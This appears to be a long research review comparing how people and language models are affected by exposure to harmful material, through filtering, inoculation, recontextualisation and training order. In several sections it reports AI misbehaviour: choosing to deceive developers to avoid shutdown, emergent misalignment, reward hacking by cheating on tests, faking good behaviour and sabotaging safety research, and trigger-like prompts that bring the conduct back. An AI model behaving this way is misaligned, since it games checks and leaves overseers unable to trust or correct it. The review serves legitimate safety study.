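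The 49 observational studies found stronger links. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between passively seeing radical content online and holding radical beliefs was 0.24, so exposure accounts for about 6% of the variation in beliefs (0.24 squared). The correlation with involvement in radical violence was 0.23 for passive viewing and 0.28 for active engagement with the content. The actual influence of exposure may be smaller, because people who already sympathise with a movement seek out its videos. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the evidence as low quality. The experiments also don't show the effect of thousands of exposures, which is the amount researchers have.

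Researchers may well be harder to persuade than the public, because they watch critically and know the techniques. The harms that VOX-Pol's interviewees described did not include conversion to the cause. That is mildly reassuring, but few people would admit to being converted, and a researcher who was might not stay in the field.

People are also poor judges of how much they have been persuaded. In interviews that Wolfowicz and colleagues cite, dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders said that the media had little effect on their own beliefs but had affected other people's. So a researcher's assurance that propaganda doesn't affect them is weak evidence. An institution could measure its researchers' attitudes when they start and again every year, although they would probably resent it.

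Besides causing distress, exposure can change people's beliefs in ways that no propagandist intended. In Lakomy and Bożek's survey, more than half of respondents had at some point lost hope for the future because of the material, and a similar share had been unable to trust others.

### Toxic text in measured doses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about a billion parameters on different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hateful and abusive posts. Every model also trained on the same 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the team trained two models at each level.

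More 4chan text made the models better at recognising toxic text. Up to a share of 20%, it also made their own writing more toxic, as expected. The results were surprising when the team tried to correct the models afterwards.

Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept with direction v as

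E = the largest value of |v · u|

where u runs through the directions of all the other concepts, and every direction has length 1. E is 0 if v is at right angles to all of them and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the team added examples.

Overlap limits steering, a correction method that pushes the model's internal state away from the toxic direction while the model writes. A push of size a along the toxic direction v also moves the state by a(v · u) along another concept's direction u. If the overlap is 0.8, the push moves the state 80% as far along u as along v, and the model may lose an ability unrelated to toxicity. A clearer representation has less overlap, so it allows a stronger push for the same damage.

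The larger models seemed to represent toxicity more clearly. The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each small component of a model. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the model trained with none. But the model trained with 4chan text also had more components whose classifiers were very accurate, and steering uses only the components with the most accurate classifiers.

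On one test of toxic output, scored from 0 to 100, the clean model scored 41 without steering, and the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text scored 50. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36 and the 4chan model's to 16. Strong steering lowered them to 20 and 3.

The last pair of scores overstates the benefit of the toxic data, because strong steering did more damage to the ability of the model trained on it to predict ordinary text. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 10% model under medium steering, since their average penalties on ordinary text were almost equal (2.88 and 2.85). Their scores were 20 and 8, still a clear advantage for the model trained on 4chan. That advantage disappeared on a second test, where the scores were 13 and 14.

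Adding more toxic text stopped helping at around 10%. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues found a similar curve with a common fine-tuning method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity after this training was 39 with no 4chan text, 27 at both 10% and 15%, and 29 at 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations lowered toxicity by less than two points, whatever the share of 4chan text.

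These were very small models, and an automated tool scored the toxicity. Models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, because the amount of clean text stayed fixed. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount of 4chan text by experiment, and don't offer 10% as a general rule.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power might influence a model more directly. The internet contains many such stories, news reports and research papers, and a model that has learned to predict them may behave like those systems when someone addresses it as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

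The team trained four models. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the team replaced about 9% of the documents with other text to remove most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The team then put each model in thousands of imagined situations and offered it a good and a bad action, such as being honest with its developers or deceiving them to avoid a shutdown.

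| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents that showed good conduct worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also worked in situations those documents did not cover. The evidence that adding bad conduct does harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model's choices had become random, and the rise did not carry over to other situations. The drop in bad choices after text about AI was removed is better evidence that such text does some harm.

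All four models then went through identical fine-tuning. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good conduct. The model trained on bad conduct now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think this may be the effect Li and colleagues found, where early exposure makes a tendency easier to correct. It may also be chance, since there was only one model per condition. But when the team added the bad-conduct documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm survived fine-tuning.

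Many of the good-conduct documents discuss the bad action openly, describing an AI that considers it and explains why it rejects it, so the explanation may be responsible for some of the effect. The training also lowered average scores on general tests by two to four points. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools, and they were too weak to attempt such tasks. The good-conduct documents also gave no protection against a known problem in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

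### Comparing the doses

Neither experiment measured anything like distress. A higher toxicity score is a change in what a model writes, so it is closer to persuasion than to secondary trauma, and the advice about breaks and muted sound has no obvious use for models. We can still compare how the effect changes with the amount of exposure in people and in models.

Before correction, more 4chan text makes the model's output more toxic, which resembles the worrying reading of Lakomy and Bożek's survey, that more exposure is worse. The useful middle range appears only after correction. A developer who plans to release a base model with no further training would get the best result on Li and colleagues' measure of toxic output by using none of this text. The studies of researchers and moderators could not have found a useful middle range, because they measured how exposure harms people and not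 whether it makes them better at the job. An analyst who has seen 500 videos may well judge the next one more accurately than one who has seen five. Without a measure of that benefit, the evidence can support a limit but can't identify a best amount.

It is also unclear whether dose should be measured as a share of the training data or as a total amount. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 10% was about two billion tokens of 4chan. To get the same effect in a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a developer would need a trillion tokens of 4chan if the share matters, but only two billion, or 0.02% of the corpus, if the amount matters. The experiment doesn't show which matters, because the share and the amount rose together. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good-conduct documents by adding 500 million tokens of them late in training, about a tenth of what they used when they added them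 throughout. The total amount is therefore clearly not all that matters for that kind of text.

Li and colleagues' results fit O'Brien's suspicion that filtering doesn't work for broad tendencies such as abusive writing, but they don't apply to dangerous knowledge. A model that knows what abuse looks like can learn to avoid it, and the knowledge itself is fairly harmless. Adding text on how to make a nerve agent might likewise make it easier to train a model to refuse, but it would also teach the model how to make one.

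## Exposure with context: warnings, explanations and stated purpose

Teachers who show a recruitment video in a class about extremism usually say who made it, point out what is false or manipulative in it, and explain why the class is watching. Toxicologists in training often learn about a poison through a patient's case, so they learn how to diagnose and treat the poisoning along with the harm it does. In Finland, Hynninen paired each hacking tool with questions about its legal and illegal uses.

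A student who knows the source can discount its claims, and one who has heard the rebuttal can answer the same claim when it turns up elsewhere. Students who are told the purpose know they are there to analyse the material, not to follow it. Most of these practices rest on custom, but psychologists have tested warnings and rebuttals on people, and AI researchers have tested close equivalents on models.

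### Inoculating people against propaganda

In attitudinal inoculation, people see a weakened or refuted form of a persuasive message so that they resist the real one. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s, hoping to protect people from brainwashing. In the first experiments, people who read an attack on something they believed, along with its refutation, later resisted a stronger attack better than people who had read only arguments in favour of the belief. Psychologists later repeated the comparison with 679 people and got similar results.

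*Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 41 inoculation experiments that found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Experiments with extremist propaganda have found smaller effects. In *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*, Braddock (2018) showed left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda to 357 people online. Three quarters of them first read a message that warned about the propaganda and rebutted its claims. Their average score for intending to support the extremist group was 35.4, compared with 45.0 for the rest. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, which means that about 58% of the time, a randomly chosen person who wasn't warned would express more support than one who was. It made no detectable difference whether the warning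 came from a researcher or a former extremist.

In *Vaccinating Against Hate*, Braddock (2019) traced inoculation's effect on support for the group to two changes. Inoculated people reacted more strongly against being persuaded and found the group less credible.

Braddock's warnings rebutted the specific claims people were about to read. Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, tested a more general warning with 591 people in the UK. Half watched a five-minute video on three misleading techniques (hasty generalisation, appeals to emotion, and setting groups against each other), which never mentioned Islam. The others watched a video about money and bitcoin. Everyone then watched either an Islamophobic or an Islamist video. Those who had seen the warning rated this video about 0.3 standard deviations less reliable,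 and their agreement with it and willingness to share it were each about 0.2 standard deviations lower. The warning worked about equally well against both kinds of propaganda, but it had no effect on which video people chose to watch next, the only measure of behaviour rather than self-report.

Neither experiment had a group that saw no propaganda, so we can't tell whether the propaganda persuaded anyone. In the experiments that Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed, exposure had almost no average effect on support for political violence, so a warning that lowers support by 0.3 standard deviations probably does more than cancel the propaganda's effect. The warning may turn people against the group in general, or show them which answer the researchers hope for. Lewandowsky and Yesilada think the second explanation is unlikely, because in other work inoculation made people better at telling true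 information from false, not just more suspicious of everything.

Saleh's team had people practise the manipulation themselves. In the game *Radicalise*, the player is chief recruiter for a fictional group that wants to blow up the polar ice caps, and has to find a vulnerable person, win their trust, isolate them and push them into a crime. The team randomly assigned 291 people to play either *Radicalise* or Tetris for about 15 minutes. Those who played *Radicalise* became better at spotting manipulative messages and at identifying who might be vulnerable to them, skills that would also help a recruiter. The trial did not measure whether they became harder to recruit.

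The protection doesn't last long unless it is reinforced. Lewandowsky and Yesilada did not measure this, but they report that inoculation typically fades over some weeks. In one study they cite, the benefits of a 15-minute game about misinformation wore off within two months, but lasted at least three months when the researchers tested people repeatedly during that time. An extremism researcher who heard one warning in the first week of a degree would presumably have little protection left by the end of it.

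### Repetition works against the warning

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found in experiments that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. They call this the illusory truth effect. Warning people that some of the statements are false usually weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Lewandowsky and Yesilada note that attempts to correct misinformation have mixed and often incomplete success.

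This is a problem for anyone who refutes propaganda by quoting it, because each refutation repeats the claims. A general warning about techniques avoids the problem because it doesn't repeat them. Researchers who analyse hundreds of videos can't avoid the repetition, though they may think harder about the claims than a casual viewer does.

Repetition is a bigger worry with language models because pretraining trains them only to predict text. If a document warns that a claim is false and then states it, the model still reduces its training loss by predicting each word of the claim, just as it would if the claim were true. The warning can help only as context, by teaching the model that such claims tend to follow such warnings, and a model that retained the claim without the warning would have learned a falsehood.

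Models can learn falsehoods that carry no warning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on invented documents behaved as if the documents' false claims were true, even under hostile questioning. A warning label would have to overcome that tendency, and the model would have to connect the warning to the claim even when a user asks about it in different words.

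### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to supply context during pretraining in *Safety Pretraining*, where they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had a large language model score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then used about 10,000 of the scored examples to train a small classifier. They scored 600 billion tokens of text with both the classifier and a second language model, and used the higher score to decide how to treat each text.

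Text with a score of 1 to 3 went to another model for recontextualisation, which means rewriting harmful text to explain and judge its subject without removing it. The model was told to put a caution before any sensitive idea, explain why the idea was sensitive, and write sentences that would each be safe if read alone. It used 12 kinds of prompt, with formats from podcasts to classroom lectures, and the project produced 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. One example began as a bare web page showing a postcard of a lynching, with a caption and a comment box. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why people did it.

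For text scoring 4 or 5, the team instead generated refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team varied the speakers' names and occupations so that the lesson wouldn't depend on the labels "user" and "assistant". It then turned the dialogues into moral-education documents, which make the same points in the style of ordinary web articles.

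The last method adds harmfulness tags to the original unsafe passages. The tag is a special token that appears nowhere else in the corpus, and the team inserted it at random points, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. The model therefore learns to predict the tag around harmful text. When the model generates text, the developer can use these predictions in a search that keeps several possible continuations at once. At each step, the software checks the probability the model assigns to a tag coming next, discards the half of the continuations where it is highest, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

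To measure the effects, the team gave all the models the same assistant training, which included practice at refusing. Nearly all of them then refused harmful requests. The team next fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken refusals, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
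|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral-education documents as well | 20.0% |
| All of these, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst, which recalls McGuire's readers who had heard only one side. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, but a difference of five points is weak evidence for a general rule. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, however, removing text about AI reduced bad choices.

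Moral education brought the smallest gain of the four methods in the figures from Maini's team, though the team writes that it brought the largest. It cut the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues, 10.2 for the rewritten text (measured from the safest-text model) and about 12 for the tags. The order also affects the comparison, because the team added the methods one at a time and each had fewer successful requests left to prevent than the one before.

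The result depended on when the team introduced the tags. When they did so only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. The tagged model may also be less safe when someone other than its developer runs it, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the search that steers away from tagged text.

None of this lowered general test scores. The safety-trained model was at least as helpful on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, although the team acknowledges modest over-refusal elsewhere.

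### The security class

Rewriting changes the wording, tone, amount of detail and moral all at once. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues ran a much cleaner test that changed only the stated reason for a request. They introduced the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct that follows training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original set-up and repeats parts of it.

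Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. In a second dataset, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on that dataset did not misbehave on unrelated subjects.

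This is the closest experimental parallel to a teacher's stated purpose. The code in the answers was identical in both datasets, so the difference in the models' behavior has to come from the request. Neither Alashwali's nor Hynninen's study of security students isolated the effect of stated purpose as well.

Betley's team suggested that the stated purpose gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code. An assistant that puts security holes in code for an unsuspecting user looks malicious, and the training pushes the model towards being that sort of assistant. An assistant that writes the same code for a teacher who asked for it is being helpful.

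The parallel is limited because the study used fine-tuning, where the model learns its own side of a conversation, so the stated purpose excuses the model's own act. In pretraining, the model trains mostly on what other people wrote, and a preface about a security class might not have as much effect.

The stated purpose also removed less of the misconduct than it first seemed to. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the security-class data seven times. The rate of misconduct was near zero on the usual test questions, but it rose to 7.1% when the team added a remark about preparing materials for a class, even though the remark included a statement that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same remark. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, hardly showed the effect (0.3%).

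In the Emirates, students attacked an isolated network in class and then misused the skill elsewhere. GPT-4.1, by contrast, generally behaved well but behaved badly when prompts contained phrases that suggested a class. This is inconvenient because real security teachers use such phrases all the time.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Inoculation prompting turns the security-class result into a method. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. (The name comes from the psychology, but the resemblance is loose, as nothing in the examples has to be weakened or refuted.)

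In one example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), the programming problem is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor. The only test supplied is that the function should return 2 for 10. The training answer cheats by always returning 2. A model trained on many such answers learns to cheat on new problems. When asked for a function that takes the first item from each of several lists, it writes one that just returns the test's expected answer.

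For the inoculated model, the team kept the cheating answers but added a line to each problem asking for code that works only on the test provided. When prompted without that line after training, the model wrote a proper function for the lists. Although every training example was a cheat, with two of the four instructions the team tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The team thinks the model still learned useful things from the examples, such as how to follow instructions and lay out code.

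The likely reason lies in the training penalty. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of p, the training pushes up that token's score in proportion to

1 − p

Suppose that, without the instruction, the model gives a cheating answer's key token a probability of 0.01. The push is then 0.99, close to the maximum. If the instruction to cheat raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1. The instruction has already made the model likely to cheat, so training on the answer teaches it little about cheating in general.

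Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this in a toy experiment. They trained models on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they added an instruction during training that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English afterwards. The instruction had made only the Spanish unsurprising. In the insecure-code experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example almost eliminated the broad misconduct.

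An instruction works only if the model already connects it with the trait. Tan's team taught one model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals. In a version with German, the character's name had no effect on a model that had not first learned the connection. This matters for pretraining because a model that has only just begun to learn can't interpret a preface well.

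### The trait comes back

Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change how well it works. Wichers' team wanted to stop models from agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics. An instruction to "behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "respond as if" worked much worse. The team recommends testing candidate instructions before training and choosing the one that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour. In four of their five cases, the correlation between that strength and success was between 0.57 and 0.90.

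More seriously, the trait often remains and appears when the instruction is present. Dubiński's team trained models on 90 individually innocuous personal facts that together match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 facts. The team then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training. In most runs, the models then almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. The claim also returned under an instruction to be funny when roleplaying and, in some models, under one *never* to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation instruction, the trait returned only when the wording was very similar.

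The insecure-code models had the same weakness. After inoculation with the "malicious, evil" instruction, they misbehaved when told to be a truth-seeking AI, a prompt that did not make the original model misbehave.

These models were trained mostly on text they had not written. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers using examples it had written itself, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer led to misconduct, and the exact training instruction led to it 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6% with text from other sources. Nearly all pretraining text is written by people, so pretraining resembles the case that produced more misconduct.

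Diluting bad examples with good ones doesn't solve this either. In another of Dubiński's experiments, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. GPT-4.1 then gave bad answers to the standard questions at most about 2% of the time, but 31% of the time when instructed to format its answers like code. Any harmful text in a pretraining mixture is far more dilute than that, which may make the leftover behaviour rarer but also makes it harder for testers to find.

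The method has nevertheless spread to real products. According to Jose and Stastny, a 2025 study at Anthropic found that models which learned by trial and error to cheat on programming tasks later faked good behaviour and sabotaged safety research, and that inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy tested. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with other models and found no measurable benefit from the prompts, though Jose and Stastny did find one in their own set-up.

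### Inoculation before the fact

Inoculation prompting requires a developer to know which training examples will teach something bad. Several proposals from 2026 would prepare the model earlier. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* suggests adding invented documents about AI systems that exploit flaws in their training tasks but are otherwise well behaved. (Reward hacking is the usual term for that kind of cheating.)

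The argument treats training as evidence from which the model works out what sort of AI it is. Take some invented numbers. Say a model starts out 90% weighted towards being a good AI, 9% towards an evil one and 1% towards a good one that cheats on tests. The good AI cheats on 1% of tasks, and the other two on 90%. After the model has cheated once, the weight on "evil" becomes

(0.09 × 0.9) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82

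If documents had raised the harmless cheat's share to 20% by lowering the good AI's share, the result would be about 0.30. The cheating would have a more innocent explanation, as the insecure code did in the security class.

The proposal notes that reading about cheats might lead the model to cheat sooner and more often, and that the benefit might not extend far beyond situations like those in the documents. In a comment on the proposal, a member of a team that includes most of the *Alignment Pretraining* team reported "modestly positive results" from a similar approach, but didn't consider it ready for production.

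Jose and Stastny found that training a model to see reward hacking as useful can backfire. They wrote about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, describing reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair faults, and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these and an equal amount of ordinary text. After this training, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. They then had it learn by trial and error on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. An ordinary inoculation prompt kept the score about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

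The same technique could create a new association. A model trained on documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences began to reason that way about ethics after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that a modest number of documents can add a link but can't override one already established in pretraining, in this case between cheating and being bad. The documents may even have strengthened that existing link by mentioning the subject so often, which would be the closest parallel in this literature to the illusory truth effect.

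This doesn't settle the matter for pretraining proper. The documents came late, after the model had trained on trillions of tokens, and the experiment used only one model and one set of tasks. Including such documents from the start might prevent the link from forming. But the experiment does undermine the usual check of questioning the model about its beliefs, because the answers didn't indicate how the model would turn out.

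*Inoculate Everything* goes further and proposes putting a statement of context before every training document, for example that the text is of unknown quality and the model is honest and harmless. A special separator that only the developer could insert would divide the statement from the document. The proposal includes no experiments and acknowledges that a model might just memorise a fixed preface and ignore it. Ignoring it would make sense, because a preface that appears on every document carries no information about any of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, responded with *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which reports better results when developers use labels they are confident in. The proposal's author sees this as compatible, since the prefaces were always meant to be as informative as possible. Either way, the developer needs a classifier good enough to find the bad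 documents.

### Skill and inclination

Nearly all the gains in these experiments are changes in propensity rather than capability. Tan's team found that the security-class models could still write insecure code, and did so about as often as models trained without the stated purpose. The inoculated models also kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, and a short instruction could bring back much of the broader misconduct. Tan and colleagues therefore distinguish the method from unlearning.

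For extremist propaganda, making a model less inclined to produce it may be most of what a developer wants. A model that can recognise a recruitment pitch and doesn't produce one unprompted is useful to a moderator, and such pitches are not especially secret. Explanations and refusal dialogues seem worth including with this material, provided that testers also try prompts that resemble the added context, since those prompts tend to bring back the unwanted behaviour.

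Adding a warning or a stated purpose to a recipe for a nerve agent leaves the steps in the text. Recontextualisation can do more, but only because the rewriter may leave steps out, which makes it a form of redaction. Maini's team asked for rewritten text that kept the facts. The team measured whether models complied with harmful requests and how much they knew about ordinary subjects, but not how much dangerous knowledge the rewriting had removed.

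## Supervision and the order of exposure

A teacher's written warning is the same for every reader. Trainees who manage poisoning cases or work with dangerous microbes also have an experienced colleague who watches their work, corrects it, and decides when they can do it alone.

### How supervision relaxes

A doctor who begins an American toxicology fellowship may see a critically poisoned patient in the first week. The programme lets new doctors work on dangerous cases but withholds authority over them. Besides treating 200 acutely poisoned patients, each doctor must consult on an average of 240 referred cases a year. The ACGME requires a medical toxicologist to supervise that work for the full 24 months. Teachers must observe the doctor directly, and a committee of at least three people reviews all the evaluations at least every six months.

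Progress depends more on ability than on time spent in training, so a quick learner can advance ahead of schedule. It also depends on the patient. Programmes must specify when a doctor who normally works with a supervisor on call still needs direct supervision.

Poison centres make similar distinctions. According to the Institute of Medicine, certified centres could let staff without nursing, pharmacy or medical training answer calls only while a certified specialist or a director was on site. Specialists had to gain certification within two years of becoming eligible. According to the University of Maryland School of Pharmacy, they must handle more than 2,000 calls to be eligible. They also need their director's recommendation, and once certified they must retake the three-hour exam every seven years. The American Board of Applied Toxicology offers a further credential. Under its rules (ABAT,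 2026), work as a poison specialist counts towards this credential only after three years of certification, or after one year of certification plus a year of fellowship training.

Kuwait had to create the job of poison specialist. *Establishment of the Kuwait Poison Control Center* describes how trainees first rotate through emergency departments and intensive care units, then manage mild and moderate cases alone but consult a toxicologist about more severe ones.

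Researchers handle the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola, in maximum-containment laboratories, where a mistake can kill the trainee. James Le Duc and colleagues reported in 2008 that the directors of most such laboratories in North America had agreed on a framework for training. Under it, newcomers study the principles of containment, practise the procedures and work beside a mentor before they may enter alone. No standard certificate existed, and the directors wanted each laboratory to keep a record, with an expiry date, of what a person could do there.

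Supervision of this kind mainly prevents accidents. A mentor can see that a trainee has torn a glove or misjudged a dose of antidote. It is much harder to foresee whether a competent trainee will misuse the knowledge five years later, and laboratories rely on separate staff screening for that.

### Does closer supervision prevent mistakes?

Kathleen Finn and colleagues tested closer supervision directly at Massachusetts General Hospital and published the results in 2018. Twenty-two senior doctors each supervised teams of junior doctors in two ways, in random order. Under the usual supervision, they heard about new patients and were otherwise available for advice. Under the closer supervision, they also joined the daily rounds for patients already on the ward. The researchers found 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the usual supervision and 91.1 with the closer kind (p = 0.21).

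Judging roughly from that p-value, the true effect could be anywhere from about 40 fewer errors per 1,000 patient-days to about 10 more. Closer supervision may well have helped, but the trial was too small to tell. Under closer supervision, the most junior doctors spoke for 55 minutes on rounds instead of 64 and felt less efficient and less autonomous.

Meeta Kerlin and colleagues had reported a similar comparison in 2013, from an intensive care unit at the University of Pennsylvania. A senior specialist stayed in the unit overnight in randomly chosen weeks, and in the other weeks the junior doctors on duty could telephone one. Among about 1,600 patients, the specialist's presence had no detectable effect on deaths or length of stay.

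Both trials measured what happened to patients, which is rare in this field. But they compared more supervision with less in hospitals that already had plenty, so their results don't show what would happen without any. Supervision is also partly meant to reduce the mistakes doctors make later, and neither trial followed the junior doctors into independent practice.

The ACGME judges fellowships partly by exam results. A toxicology programme meets the exam standard if at least 80% of its graduates pass their certifying exam, or if its pass rate is not in the bottom 5% of programmes.

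### What safety courses measure

Reviews of workplace safety training disagree about whether practice works better than lectures. Michael Burke and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2006 and found that the more actively a course involved workers, the more they learned and the fewer accidents and injuries followed. Lynda Robson and colleagues included only randomised trials in their 2012 review, and found 22. The trials gave strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but not enough evidence that it prevents injuries or illness, or that a highly engaging session works better than a less engaging one.

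The teams probably disagree because they accepted different kinds of studies. Burke's review relied heavily on studies without random assignment, and an employer that pays for hands-on practice may also buy better equipment. Practice presumably still helps with physical skills, such as taking off a contaminated suit, but the accident figures don't establish that.

Biorisk management courses are usually evaluated with a test before and after. *Implementation and evaluation of a training program* reports on refresher courses for staff from 12 laboratories in Azerbaijan. The median score rose from 30% to 75% in 2013, and from 57% to 82% in 2014. If mostly the same people attended both years and took similar tests, they had lost about 40% of the first year's gain before the second course began. One trainee scored zero on the final test in 2013, and the organisers later found that the trainee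 couldn't read Azerbaijani.

A five-day course in Burkina Faso had similar results. *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso* reports an average improvement of 31.7% among 15 staff, whose final scores ranged from about 80% to 100%. Such scores show that people learned the material, at least in the short term, but not that they had fewer spills afterward.

Other evaluations asked trainees to rate themselves. In *Sustainable Laboratory Capacity Building After the 2014 Ebola Outbreak*, laboratory leaders in Guinea rated their understanding of biorisk at 2 before the training and 4 after it, but only four of the eleven leaders answered. *Practice and experience in the teaching system of clinical pharmacy laboratory* found that about two thirds of 38 students felt much more conscious of safety after training, but only eight thought they could handle an emergency perfectly.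 *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* evaluated a course for African laboratories by whether people applied the training at work. This is a more useful outcome, but the evaluation relied on a questionnaire to former participants.

### Two ingredients

Human training usually moves from safer to more dangerous work under a supervisor who responds to mistakes. So when a programme produces good graduates, nobody can tell whether the order of exposure or the supervision was responsible.

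A simulation could separate the effects of supervision from those of the order of exposure. Trainees would practise containment procedures with a harmless dye that glows under ultraviolet light. Half would go from easy tasks to hard ones, and half would do the tasks in random order. Within each half, some would have a mentor who corrects them and some would not. At the end, the researchers would count the splashes in each group. With language models, developers can already vary the order alone, since pretraining has no supervisor.

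### When harmful subjects enter the text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment on order. The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model's training data covered harmful subjects from the start (0%), through the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and harmfulness tags that Maini's team had developed. Two others trained only on safe text until the researchers added the same kinds of material, after 20% of training for one and 60% for the other. A fourth was trained only on safe text (100%). All the models had the same text sources, design, training settings and later assistant training.

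The team then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. The best starting point depended on how the model generated text and what had happened to it since pretraining.

| Test | Start that gave the safest model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after assistant training | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after further training on mathematics | about 20% |
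| Search that avoids tagged text, at all three stages | 0% |
| The same search, against attacks optimised by software | 20% or 60% |

For ordinary use, a period of safe text first seems to help, and starting at around 20% also held up best against later training. The special search worked best when the tags were present from the beginning, probably because the model had longer to learn what they marked. Before assistant training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary generation.

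Sam and colleagues compare this order to how people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. They suggest that a model that already has a stable grasp of language can absorb the safety material more deeply, but they didn't test that explanation.

Waiting may also have left the models with less knowledge. The model that started at 0% answered 12.7% of questions correctly on a trivia test, while those that started at 60% and 100% answered about 6% correctly. But average scores across seven tests differed by less than two points.

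A model that starts later also sees less of the new material. If the team added it at a steady rate, the model that started at 60% got only 40% as much as the one that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues reply that the amount can't fully explain the results, because more material didn't consistently make models safer. That rules out a simple rule that more is better, but a middle amount could still be best, as Li's team found for toxic text. Separating the two effects would require giving each model the same total and varying only when it arrives.

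### Suppression at intervals

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) came closer to that design in *DETER* while studying a different problem, which was how to make knowledge harder to restore after a developer has filtered it out. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

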